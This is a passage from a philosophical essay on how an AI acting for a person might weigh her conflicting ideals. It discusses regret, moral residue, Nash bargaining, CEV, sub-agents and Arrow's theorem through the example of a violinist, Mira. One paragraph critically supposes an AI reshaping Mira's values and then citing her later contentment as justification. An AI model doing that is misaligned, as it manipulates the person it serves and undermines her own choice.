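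In support, Nagel notes that success doesn't enable Gauguin to justify himself to others. Williams had already accepted this, saying that the painter acquires no right to have his family accept his reasons. But he thought a justified act can still leave someone with a justified complaint. We can be glad that a politician did something ruthless and still think the people he cheated are right to be angry. By the end of the essay, Williams is willing to concede that Gauguin's justification may not be a moral one, which brings him fairly close to Nagel. Nagel seems right that good paintings can't change what the painter did to his children. Similarly, if Mira wronged her parents by leaving, a fine career wouldn't cancel the wrong.

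Wallace (2016) argues in *Précis of The View from Here* that success doesn't justify Gauguin's decision even from his own point of view. He uses *all-in regret* to mean a preference that something in the past had been different, strong enough that you would be committed to changing it if you could. *Affirmation* is the opposite preference. When you are deeply attached to a person or project, you are also committed to affirming whatever had to happen for them to exist, which Wallace calls the *affirmation dynamic*. For example, a young mother who loves her child can't regret having conceived the child, even if her decision to do so was wrong at the time. Her inability to regret the decision doesn't make it right, and Wallace takes the same view of Gauguin's.

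Many people we love would never have existed without some past war or atrocity, and Wallace gloomily concludes that our attachments may commit us to affirming those events too. One could deny that love commits us to so much. But if Wallace is right, the fact that we affirm a decision must be a very poor guide to whether it was good.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

We still rely on later approval all the time. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she couldn't decide whether to work on a paper or see a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. This looks like good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old wondering whether to have a baby could also predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but she would be reasoning badly if she concluded that she should have one now.

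Harman thinks the mistake is to rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in no worse a position to judge then, you should have that preference now. She rejects the more obvious explanation that love would warp the girl's later judgement. The young mother might see clearly that waiting would have been better for her, and still reasonably prefer a world with her child in it.

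A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth doesn't change, so you can treat a better-informed later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and what you have become, and the fourteen-year-old doesn't have the particular child the mother loves.

Harman's example about joining the army reserves in peacetime is closer to Mira's case. The potential recruit doesn't mind her laziness and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value these traits. Harman denies that this is a good argument for enlisting but admits that the flaw is less obvious here.

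The reasoning about the paper works because working is the better choice and she would be glad for that reason. Harman lists several reasons why being glad of a choice might not show that it was better. Your gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person you would otherwise have been. The last two could easily apply to Mira, whichever life she chose.

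Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks the problem is more general. If Harman's alternative had been an evening with an old friend, she might have been glad either way, although neither evening would have changed her much. According to Howard, you learn little from being glad of one choice until you compare that with what you would think if you had made the others. This seems right, and even the argument about the paper depends on such a comparison, since Harman presumably would have regretted choosing the film.

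Howard is mainly interested in decisions people make for others, as an AI does when it acts for Mira. Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment would replace a patient's philosophical beliefs with new ones, after which she would approve of the treatment. The psychiatrist can justify the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but he can explain her gladness only by saying that he will have treated her. An AI that turned Mira into a contented performer and then cited her contentment as justification would be making the same circular argument. Howard answers that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly, because all our values have causes and the patient may come to have good reasons of her own. That is true, but Mira could have such reasons whichever life she lived.

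### Fred's box and Mira's lives

CEV's test of predicted regret gives different results depending on how much a choice changes the person who makes it.

| Choice | After the first option | After the second option | Which option the test favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred: box A or box B | Wishes he had chosen B | Is content | Box B |
| Mira, if each life wins her over: P or F | Is glad she went abroad | Is glad she came home | Neither |
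| Mira, if she always misses the other life: P or F | Wishes she had come home | Wishes she had gone abroad | Neither |

Fred wants a diamond both before and after he opens the box, so his later judgement corrects a mistake by his own standards. Yudkowsky suggests extending this test to changes of character. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat their regret afterwards much as we treat Fred's regret about the box. This works for Fred's hatred of Steve, which he already disowns. But if the AI strengthened either of Mira's ideals, the later Mira would favour that ideal, so the result would depend on which one the AI strengthened first.

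Yudkowsky also wanted distant future selves to have much more power to warn against an action than to recommend one. That is a sensible precaution against incomprehensible advice, but it doesn't help Mira much. The performer she might become would warn her against going home, and the carer would warn her against going abroad. If both warnings were binding, she might have to settle for teaching near home (T), which neither would have chosen.

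### Three ways to repair the test

One repair is to count only regret that Mira would feel whichever life she chose. Both the performer and the carer would presumably regret lying to her parents about why she was leaving, or ruining her hands by practising too much. Harman considers a related principle, that you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would regret not having done it. None of her cases is a counterexample, though she leaves open whether there are exceptions. For Mira, the principle might support phoning home every Sunday wherever she lives, but it couldn't settle where she should live.

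Even as a safeguard, shared regret would fail to rule out some harms. Howard retells A. J. Liebling's supposedly true story of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. A rule that forbade only what every later self would regret would have allowed the father to do it, because the son with broken legs was glad.

Howard's answer draws on Jon Elster's account of *adaptive preferences*, which form when people's options shrink and they unconsciously come to prefer what they can still have. The father couldn't tell whether his son would really value clowning or only make the best of it. An AI could discount such approval if it could recognise it. But whichever life Mira chooses, she will have lost the other for good by the age of fifty, so her contentment in either life, as a performer or as a carer, could be adaptive.

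Another way to repair the test is to choose the life that Mira would be *more* glad of. Harman rejects this with the example of Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and be passionately glad to have had it. If she sensibly stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad. The test would likewise favour whichever of Mira's lives made her more passionate, even if the other was just as good for her.

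The remaining repair is to ask Mira before she chooses, since she is the person the AI is supposed to be helping and she doesn't yet favour either life. Williams's objection is that her present preferences may not be relevant to the person she becomes. A more immediate difficulty is that they don't rank P and F. She may find it easier to say which later judgements she would distrust. CEV allows for this, since Fred's view of which of his desires should count is part of the procedure. Mira might refuse in advance to trust a performer who had forgotten what home was like, or a carer who had persuaded herself that she never had any talent. But that would not rule out a performer who remembers home well or a carer who knows how good she was, and each would be glad of the life she has.

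## What is owed to the ideal one gives up

Suppose Mira goes to Vienna, has the career she hoped for, and is glad she went. She has still given up being the daughter she wanted to be, and that ideal may have some claim on her. Philosophers use the term *moral residue* for a claim or obligation that remains on a person after she has justifiably chosen against it. If Mira's ideals leave residue, an AI could settle her conflict correctly and still overlook the claim of the ideal she gave up.

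### Rejected beliefs and rejected desires

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams approached this question by comparing conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief and of desire. Suppose Mira believes that her audition is on the fourth and also that it is on a Tuesday, and then notices that the fourth is a Wednesday. At least one of these beliefs must be false. When she checks the letter and reads "Tuesday the third", she stops believing that the audition is on the fourth, because to decide that a belief is false is to give it up, and she has no reason to miss it.

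Desires are different. If Mira wants both to rehearse and to go to a friend's dinner, and she rehearses, she may still want to be at the dinner at nine o'clock, and she needn't have been wrong to want it. Williams thought that obligations are like desires in this way, so someone who acts on one of two conflicting obligations hasn't discovered that the other was an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in another essay that rationality requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think this about ethical conflicts.

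If Williams is right, Frankfurt was wrong to compare ambivalence to accepting and denying the same judgement.

### How two obligations can produce a contradiction

Obligations raise a logical problem that desires don't. Suppose Mira has promised an orchestra that she will play on Saturday, and her mother that she will be at the hospital that day for an operation. Here O means "she ought to", C means "she can", A is playing and B is being at the hospital.

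1. She ought to play: OA.
2. She ought to be at the hospital: OB.
3. She can't do both: not C(A and B).
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. This is the *agglomeration principle*.
5. So she ought to do both: O(A and B).
6. If she ought to do something, she can do it. This is the principle that *ought implies can*.
7. So it is not the case that she ought to do both: not O(A and B).

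Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. Williams keeps "ought implies can" and drops agglomeration. According to Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Williams does this because nobody who understands such a conflict thinks she ought to do both things. She thinks she ought to do *each*, just as she can do each but can't do both.

Beirlaen thinks Williams gives up too much. Suppose Smith's country requires him either to fight or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to do the alternative service, but that requires combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore suggests allowing agglomeration only when a person can fulfil both obligations. This lets us combine Smith's obligations but not Mira's, since she can't fulfil both of hers.

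Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out another argument against dilemmas that doesn't use agglomeration. It relies on the principle that if you ought to do something, whatever that entails ought to be so as well. Mira ought to be at the hospital, and being there entails not playing, so she ought not to play. But she also ought to play, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, which even most defenders of dilemmas are reluctant to accept. They more often reject the principle, because it has odd results elsewhere. For example, you can't help the victim of a robbery unless there has been a robbery, so if you ought to help him, the principle implies that the robbery ought to have happened.

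Anyone who believes in conflicting obligations therefore has to give up a principle that looks plausible on its own. Mira's self-ideals don't create this difficulty unless they are also obligations, because wanting each of two things doesn't commit her to wanting both together.

Williams considered only conflicts that circumstances produce. Agamemnon could have been both a good commander and a good father if the goddess hadn't held up his ships. Williams set aside principles that no possible world could satisfy together, such as a man's beliefs that he ought to avoid all blood sports and that he ought to hunt foxes. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. Mira's two promises easily pass this test. Her ideals are harder to classify, because human psychology, rather than logic or the date of an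 operation, prevents her from being both people. We can imagine creatures who are intensely ambitious on weekdays and calmly content at weekends, so her ideals aren't strictly inconsistent, although knowing this does little to help her.

### The argument from residue

Williams and Marcus also based an argument on how people feel after a hard choice. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She has every reason to choose, yet she will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she felt none.

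Call an emotion *fitting* if it is correct about its object, as fear is when the thing feared is dangerous. The argument is then:

1. After making the best choice available, a good person fittingly feels regret or guilt about the claim she didn't meet.
2. Such feelings are fitting only if a real claim on her went unmet.
3. So the claim survived her justified choice against it.

Williams and Marcus drew the stronger conclusion that such a person does something wrong whatever she does.

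Earl Conee denies premise 1 where it concerns guilt, and so does McConnell (1978) in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. Everyone agrees that Sophie should feel dreadful. But guilt involves believing that you have done wrong, so calling guilt fitting assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Regret doesn't involve that belief. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she rightly doesn't think she has wronged him. The intensity of Sophie's feeling doesn't show whether it is guilt or regret, since regret can be just as intense as remorse.

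In *Moral Dilemmas Revisited* (2002), Philippa Foot argues against both Marcus and Williams that feeling guilty doesn't imply that you *are* guilty, an objection that bears on premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case much like Williams's lorry driver, in which a careful motorist feels guilty about a child's death that wasn't his fault.

A defender of the argument could reply that the motorist's guilt is understandable but not fitting. That would rescue premise 2, but Conee could then say the same about Sophie's guilt, which the argument has to assume is fitting. Basing the argument on regret instead doesn't help much, because fitting regret doesn't show that a claim was violated. You can fittingly regret a fire at your neighbour's house even if nobody had a claim on you to prevent it.

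Marcus defends guilt partly on practical grounds. If people feel guilty whichever obligation they fail to meet, they have a motive to arrange their lives and institutions to reduce such conflicts. After one awful Saturday, Mira might stop accepting concerts in weeks when her mother may need her. That is a good reason not to try to get rid of the guilt, but a feeling can be useful without being accurate. A walker's fear of all snakes, for example, may protect him from the dangerous ones even though others are harmless.

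There is more agreement about what Mira should *do* afterwards. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that violating an obligation may call for an explanation, an apology or some compensation even when violating it wasn't wrong. So even if Mira is right to play on Saturday, she still owes her mother a serious attempt to make amends.

But we sometimes make up for a choice even when there was no earlier claim. The philosopher Simon Blackburn imagines a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team and then encourages Belinda and gives her tips. Belinda had no claim to be picked, and the coach is simply being decent. Mira's promise to her mother is different, because her mother was entitled to rely on it.

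### Regret, guilt and grief for a personal ideal

Most of these examples involve promises or other people's lives. A self-ideal may involve neither, and whether anything remains of it after one gives it up depends on which feeling one means.

Regret is the easiest case. It is fitting when something good has been lost, even if no one did wrong, and both of the lives Mira could choose contain real goods. If she stays at home, she can regret the concerts she will never play without wishing she had chosen differently, as Gauguin's case showed.

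Guilt is fitting only if Mira has wronged someone. Gowans (1994) holds that wrongdoing is sometimes inescapable, because our responsibilities to *persons* can conflict and it is wrong to violate them even then. On his view, Mira could be guilty of failing her parents even if she was right to leave. But her ideal of the devoted daughter goes well beyond what she owes them. She could arrange good care, visit often, and keep every promise, yet still fall far short of the daughter she hoped to become, and guilt wouldn't fit that further shortfall.

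If Mira gives up the stage instead, it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Immanuel Kant thought people have a duty to themselves to develop their talents, so a Kantian might say she has wronged herself. The usual reply is that you can release yourself from a duty to yourself, just as you can release someone else from a promise to you. Guilt about the lost career therefore seems misplaced, unless other people made sacrifices because she assured them she would pursue it.

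That leaves grief, which may be the most natural response to a self one will never become. Although people mostly grieve for someone who existed, a person whose engagement ends can grieve for the marriage that never took place, because she had become attached to it and had begun to arrange her life around it. Mira has likewise been preparing since childhood to be a great violinist. She can grieve for the violinist she won't become without having wronged anybody or thinking that the life she lost was better than the one she has.

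Grief calls for some honesty from Mira, though it doesn't show that she owes the lost ideal any further action. If she ends her grief by persuading herself that she never really cared about music, she is wrong about her own past. If she instead came to think, for good reasons, that the ambition had been vanity all along, she would no longer hold the ideal and might have little left to grieve for.

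### What people regret for longest

Psychologists distinguish the *ideal self*, the person you hope to be, from the *ought self*, the person your duties require you to be. Davidai and Gilovich (2018), in *The ideal road not taken*, ran six studies and found that people's most enduring regrets more often concern the ideal self than the ought self.

Jarrett (2018), in *We are haunted more by regrets about not becoming the person we wanted to be*, describes studies of hundreds of people, some of them students but most recruited through Amazon's survey website. In most of the studies, the researchers explained the difference between ideal-self and ought-self regrets, then asked participants to list, name and categorise their own. Participants said they had ideal-self regrets more often, by 72 per cent to 28. Ideal-self regrets also made up 57 per cent of the regrets they listed from their lives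 so far and 76 per cent of their single biggest regrets.

Davidai and Gilovich think this is partly because people deal with the two kinds of regret differently. Participants who described a real ought-self regret rated it as more urgent than those who described an ideal-self regret, and said they had done more to put it right. In the last study, 157 people recalled either a resolved regret or an unresolved one. Resolved regrets were more likely to concern the ought self, and unresolved ones the ideal self.

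Mira sincerely wants to be a devoted daughter, so that is part of her ideal self as well as her ought self. The studies compare dreams with duties, whereas her conflict is between two dreams, one of which includes some duties. They therefore don't show that she would regret giving up music for longer than neglecting her parents, or that she should choose the stage. In Medical Xpress' *Woulda, coulda, shoulda* (2018), Gilovich advises people to go ahead without waiting for inspiration or worrying about what others will think. That would help someone too shy to take singing lessons, but it wouldn't help Mira decide which ideal to act on.

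*The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a replication. Across two studies with a total of 1,998 Chinese and American participants, people felt more regret about falling short of their ideal selves than of their ought selves. The pattern for guilt was more complicated. The regret finding supports the link between regret and ideals, but not the claim about which regrets last. Separating the two emotions is also useful because older research often failed to distinguish them. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans mention a study that ranked regret second only to love among the emotions people named in everyday talk, but had counted guilt and remorse as regret.

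Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related finding, reported by Gilovich and Victoria Medvec in 1994, that people looking back over their whole lives mostly regret what they *didn't* do. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) repeated one of the original studies with visitors to a Chicago science museum. The table shows whether people were troubled more by regrets about what they did or about what they didn't do.

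| Study | Period | Something they did | Something they didn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, 32 people | Past week | 53% | 47% |
| 1994, 32 people | Whole life | 16% | 84% |
| 2023, 2,600 people | Last few days | 58% | 42% |
| 2023, 2,600 people | Whole life | 51% | 49% |

The balance shifted towards regretting inaction in both studies, but the large majority found in 1994 did not reappear. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication and suggest that many of the visitors were too young to have long-standing regrets. The result is also a reason not to rely heavily on percentages from a single set of studies, including those about ideal selves.

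Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) found in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* that adults more often reported lifetime regrets about things they hadn't done, but felt slightly more intense regret about things they had done. People also tended to regret a decision less intensely if they thought it had been justified.

None of this shows whether the regret is fitting. A regret may last because the loss was great or because the person never did anything about it, and it may be out of proportion to the loss. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people used imperfect test scores to choose between two job candidates. Those who never learned the rejected candidate's true ability felt more regret than those who did. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) reports a possible explanation, that people overestimate how good the runner-up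 was. An option becomes the runner-up because it looks good, and some options look better than they are when the evidence is imperfect.

Mira will never learn how her other life would have gone. She may picture the concerts or Sunday lunches she gave up and forget the airports or arguments that would have come with them. A good simulation could correct that picture, which might lessen her regret. But some regret might remain, because even an accurate picture could show her something she had good reason to want.

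## One person as several bargaining agents

If both of Mira's ideals will still matter to her whatever she chooses, an AI could treat them as two parties negotiating a deal. It could then look for terms that suit both instead of choosing one over the other. Models of this kind divide a person into *sub-agents*, parts that are assumed to have their own preferences. Whether this makes sense depends on what the parts are like and when each of them can influence the person's decisions.

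### Selves that take turns

The economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career studying threats and commitments between hostile states. In "The Intimate Contest for Self-Command" (1980), he described similar tactics within one person. People sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and one who loves tobacco. The selves are in charge at different times, so each can prepare for the other's turn. A man may put his alarm clock across the bedroom at night because he knows he will want to switch it off in the morning.

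The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explained such reversals by the way people discount the future. In his *hyperbolic* formula, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A / (1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose an evening at the cinema is worth 60 to Mira, while practising that evening would lead to a better concert two days later, worth 100. With k = 1, her preference changes as the evening approaches.

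| When she compares them | Film | Better concert | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the film | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 | The concert |
| Two days before | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 | Neither |
| On the evening itself | 60 | 100/3 = 33.3 | The film |

If each day of delay took the same percentage off a reward, as in standard economic models, her preference would never reverse.

Ainslie thinks people cope by a kind of bargaining between their successive selves. Tonight's Mira can't force next week's Mira to practise, but she knows that if she gives in tonight, she'll have less reason to expect to hold out next week. Each evening therefore tests a rule, such as "no films before concerts", and if she breaks it, she stands to lose more than one evening's practice.

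Mira's conflict between music and home doesn't follow this pattern. The film loses its appeal when it is ten days away, but the stage and her parents both still matter to Mira when she thinks about where to live in ten years, so neither attracts her just because it is close. Schelling's contest fits her a little better, since she sometimes swings from one ideal to the other. But his selves take turns, whereas Mira can miss home in the middle of a concert.

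### Sides that are present together

Sub-agents that operate at the same time are a better model of two lasting ideals. In "Why Subagents?", John Wentworth considered an agent that won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of swaps, yet giving each topping a single score can't capture its preferences. Wentworth suggested modelling it as a committee whose members each have a veto.

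This explains why a flat with a balcony doesn't tempt Mira to move home from Vienna. The artist in her would veto the move, just as the carer would veto leaving home for the stage. Neither would veto swapping her life at home (F) for the same life with a balcony (F+).

Four years later, Wentworth and a co-author withdrew part of this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that such a committee can do better by signing a contract. Suppose Mira were going to receive a long series of offers to change her life. The carer could agree to allow some moves from F to performing abroad (P), and the artist could agree to allow some moves from P to F+. If they used a lottery to balance the two concessions, Mira would be abroad as often as before, but would spend in F+ some of the time she would otherwise have spent in F. After enough contracts like this, the committee would behave like a single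 agent with a complete ranking.

Wentworth and his co-author call this an intuitive sketch, and it assumes that both sides expect the same offers. The sketch gives Mira little reason to complete her preferences, because she may choose between these lives only once and would gain only a balcony. It also does not specify which contract the two sides would sign.

### Nash's solution for Mira

The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer to that question in 1950. Each side scores every outcome, including the *default*, which is what happens if they fail to agree. A side's gain from an outcome is its score for that outcome minus its score for the default. Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Multiplying favours balance, since gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

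Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: no available option is better for both sides than the chosen one, sides in identical positions are treated the same, rescaling either side's scores doesn't change the choice, and removing options that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't change it either.

Here are invented scores for Mira's three lives, where T is teaching music near home. Suppose that if she can't decide, she'll drift into an office job that scores 2 on each ideal.

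| Life | Artist's score | Carer's score | Gains over (2, 2) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8 and −2 | Ruled out, since the carer loses |
| T | 6 | 7 | 4 and 5 | 20 |
| F | 0 | 10 | −2 and 8 | Ruled out, since the artist loses |

The rule also applies to lotteries. An even chance of P or F gives each ideal 5 on average, so each gains 3 and the product is 9. No lottery gives a product above 20, so the solution is T.

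Now suppose that Mira already has a modest contract abroad, and that her default is therefore (5, 0). T now offers gains of 1 and 7, with a product of 7. But a lottery that gives her T with probability q, and otherwise P, does better:

1. The artist's average score is 10 − 4q, a gain of 5 − 4q.
2. The carer's average score is 7q, a gain of 7q.
3. The product is 35q − 28q², which is largest when q = 5/8.

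The solution is a lottery of 3/8 P and 5/8 T, with a product of about 10.9. If Mira were already at home, with a default of (0, 5), the solution would be 5/6 T and 1/6 F. Her ideals and her scores for the three lives are the same in every case, but the solution shifts towards the life she is already leading.

Nash's rule avoids a problem with adding scores up. Nobody knows how many points of being a great artist are worth one point of being a devoted daughter, so we could equally multiply all the artist's scores by three. P then becomes (30, 0) and T becomes (18, 7). T originally had the highest sum, with 13 against 10 for each of the others, but now P has the highest, with 30 against 25 for T. The Nash solution is still T, because the artist's default also triples, from 2 to 6, and T's product rises from 20 to 60. The disadvantage is that the solution would also stay the same if Mira really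 did care three times as much about music.

### Choosing the default

When two people bargain, the default is usually what each will do if the talks fail. Mira can't walk away from a negotiation with herself, so an AI would have to choose what counts as failure.

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how to act under *moral uncertainty*, that is, without knowing which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament where delegates for each theory negotiate, with more delegates for the theories you think more likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea and preferred a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, applied a version of Nash's solution instead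 of voting. According to Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, they tentatively judged this approach inferior to the leading alternative, which weights each theory's assessment of an act by the theory's probability.

These approaches can base each theory's weight on how likely it is to be true. If you think one theory is twice as likely as another, you have some reason to give it twice the influence. But Mira isn't unsure which of her ideals is the true one, so an AI can't use probabilities to decide how much influence to give each.

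Dividing her effort between ideals is also harder than dividing money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a philanthropist who splits her donations between charities in proportion to her confidence in the theories that recommend them. Half a donation still does some good, but someone who does half the practice a soloist needs may get much less than half the value of becoming one.

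Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that the answer can depend on whether the parties settle each decision separately or all of them together. This matters for the assistant that manages Mira's diary. Suppose a rehearsal clashes with a family lunch in each of two weeks. In the week of a big concert, the rehearsal is worth 9 to the artist and the lunch 3 to the carer. In the week of her father's birthday, the rehearsal is worth 3 and the lunch 9. Suppose also that the default is to miss both events, which is worth nothing to either side. Under Nash's rule, settling each week separately means tossing a coin each time, which gives each ideal an average total of 6. Settling both weeks together means Mira goes to the rehearsal before the concert and to the birthday lunch, so each ideal gets 9. Settling the clashes together is clearly better, but nobody could list in advance every clash that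 Mira will face.

One possible default is a *random dictator*, where one party is drawn by lot and decides everything. For Mira, that is an even chance of P or F, which is worth 5 to each party, and Nash's rule then gives T a probability of 55/56. A random dictator seems fair because it favours neither ideal, but it can lead to very bad results.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, considers a version of CEV in which delegates for everyone's extrapolated volitions bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates would agree to a lesser but still horrible punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his example, 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is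 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the default lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would rather hand over all the resources than risk the draw.

Something similar could happen within one person. Suppose part of Mira wants her to suffer for having thought of leaving her parents. With a random dictator as the default, that part could win large concessions merely because it would ruin both lives if it won the draw. For the case of many people, Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore a preference about someone unless the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. This rule is hard to apply within Mira because each of her ideals includes some disapproval of the other's motives. It would be easier to count only the attitudes she identifies with, as Frankfurt might suggest. That would exclude a self-hatred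 she disowns, but it would not exclude the harshness towards themselves that some people endorse.

Anyone who uses Nash's rule for Mira therefore has to justify the default, just as anyone who adds up scores has to justify the weights. Trying several defaults helps a little. T gets a probability of at least 5/8 under all four defaults above, which is some reason to take it seriously. But if Mira already had an excellent career abroad, with a default of (9, 0), T would get only 1/8. The probability would fall because her success left the carer with almost nothing to bargain with, which hardly shows that the carer's ideal matters less to her.

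### Are ideals the kind of thing that can bargain?

An ideal has no beliefs and can't make an offer or keep a promise. Wentworth's committee is a way of describing behaviour, and a diner who refuses every swap might just dislike change. One can reply that Nash's rule needs only scores, so "the artist agrees" just means that a life does well enough by one of Mira's ideals. The rule can then still be applied, but there is less reason to follow it. A deal between two people binds them because they agreed to it, whereas here nobody has agreed to anything unless Mira does.

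It is also unclear why Mira's parts should have a claim to fair treatment. If a deal between two sisters gives one almost everything, the other loses out and can complain. But if Mira gives almost everything to music, the same woman both gains and loses.

A compromise may also satisfy neither ideal. The example above assumed that T scores well, but teaching near home wouldn't settle which motives Mira should cultivate, and both ideals might regard it as a failure. Suppose T's true score is (3, 3), with a default of (2, 2). Nash's rule then favors an even lottery between P and F over T. Each ideal does better on average than it would under T, but after the draw one gets everything and the other gets nothing.

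Jeff Sebo's *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism* defends compromise in a way that doesn't depend on the parts having rights. It discusses people whose beliefs, desires and character differ between situations, such as home and work. Sebo admits that such people are more likely to change their minds, act against their own judgement, pursue things half-heartedly and hold false beliefs. But they can also try out several ways of living, develop a character that suits each of their roles, fall back on one part of life when another goes wrong, and learn from their own disagreements. John Stuart Mill defended a free society on similar grounds.

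Sebo thinks nobody knows in advance how unified a particular person ought to be, so people should tolerate inner conflict while they find out, though he doesn't conclude that they should try to be divided. He calls this a *liberal system of individual self-government*, in which a person's different sides commit to fair rules and may restrain one another only to enforce those rules. If you want a promotion while at work and a less demanding job while at home, a fair compromise might be to keep the job you have. If by day you want to be home by midnight and at night you want to stay out until two, you might settle on one o'clock. You could then take steps during the day to make sure you leave by one, but not by midnight.

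This answers the worry about standing, at least for someone who accepts Sebo's utilitarian starting point. On that view, the sides should be treated fairly because doing so will probably make the whole person's life, and other people's lives, go better. It also gives an AI a reason not to unify Mira too early, since that could end an experiment she is still learning from. But splitting the difference rewards extreme demands. If your night-time self held out for four o'clock, the midpoint would move to two.

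Sebo recognises that some choices have no midpoint. If part of you wants to live in New York and part in Texas, you may have to favour one and visit the other. He thinks it is enough for the procedure to give both sides equal consideration. That may be as much as Mira can expect when she decides where to live. His proposal suits her smaller decisions better, because she can adjust a rule about phone calls or Sunday lunches after a few months, but she can't easily try out thirty years in Vienna.

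### Letting the voices talk

In *InnerPond*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people listen to their inner positions argue. It draws on Dialogical Self Theory, which holds that a self consists of many positions in conversation. The researchers first considered a debate arena, but dropped it because it implied that one voice had to win. They chose a pond instead, where each voice is a lotus leaf and all the leaves share roots.

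Seventeen young adults in South Korea, with an average age of 27, took part while each was choosing between two careers. A week before a two-hour session, they described the careers and completed questionnaires about their personality and work values. A language model used their answers to write about ten voices for each person, with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". In the session, participants edited the voices, arranged them on the pond, and talked to them individually. They could then choose two voices and either watch them talk to each other or mediate.

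Nine of the 17 participants kept every voice the system had written, and 12 added voices of their own. One participant paired her wish for creative freedom with her wish for money. Another said that one side usually dominates when he thinks alone, but that here he could see both more evenly. A third heard both answers and realised which one appealed to her. Two weeks later, 16 gave follow-up interviews, and some said they now asked whether a career suited them, not only what it paid or whether they could get it.

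The conversations didn't help everyone. One participant found a very negative voice exhausting, and another had a voice that kept returning to the same anxiety. Jeon and colleagues note that such voices are difficult to design, because the conversation makes no progress if a voice never changes its view, but a voice that gives way whenever the user objects no longer represents a distinct position.

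Some participants in the study found it useful to hear their conflicts from outside. The study can't show that having separate agents made it useful, because Jeon and colleagues didn't compare InnerPond with a single chatbot and intended to explore a design rather than test whether it works. Participants felt they recognized the voices, but that doesn't establish that the voices were already there. One man at first denied a voice that worried about his lack of expertise, then came to accept it as a suppressed part of himself. He may have discovered an existing anxiety, or the system may have created one by suggestion.

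InnerPond has about ten voices because the researchers asked the model for that many. It doesn't calculate a settlement, but a system that did would also have to decide how many voices to create. Suppose it gave Mira one voice for the artist and three for the carer, all with the same scores as before. With her modest contract abroad as the default, multiplying all four gains would count her care for her parents three times. This would raise the probability of T from 5/8 to 15/16, even though she would care about them exactly as much as before.

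## Voting among one person's values: Arrow's theorem within a single mind

Bargaining between Mira's ideals requires a default and a score for every life, and an AI might have neither. It might know only how each of her values ranks the three lives. It could then hold a vote, with one ballot for each value. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result about combining rankings, shows what can go wrong.

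### Three orderly rankings and a circle

Suppose Mira judges her possible lives by three values: artistry, care, and doing one thing completely rather than two things partly. Care here covers her pupils and neighbours as well as her parents, so teaching near home (T) ranks above going home to look after her family (F) for care. On the third value, F ranks first because it would take up all her time, performing abroad (P) ranks second because she would still worry about home, and T ranks last.

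| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistry | P | T | F |
| Care | T | F | P |
| Doing one thing completely | F | P | T |

Now compare the lives in pairs and let the majority of values decide:

1. P beats T, because only care favours T.
2. T beats F, because only completeness favours F.
3. F beats P, because only artistry favours P.

Each of Mira's three values ranks the possible lives in a consistent order, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever life she chose, two of the three values would rank another one higher. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox among voters in 1785.

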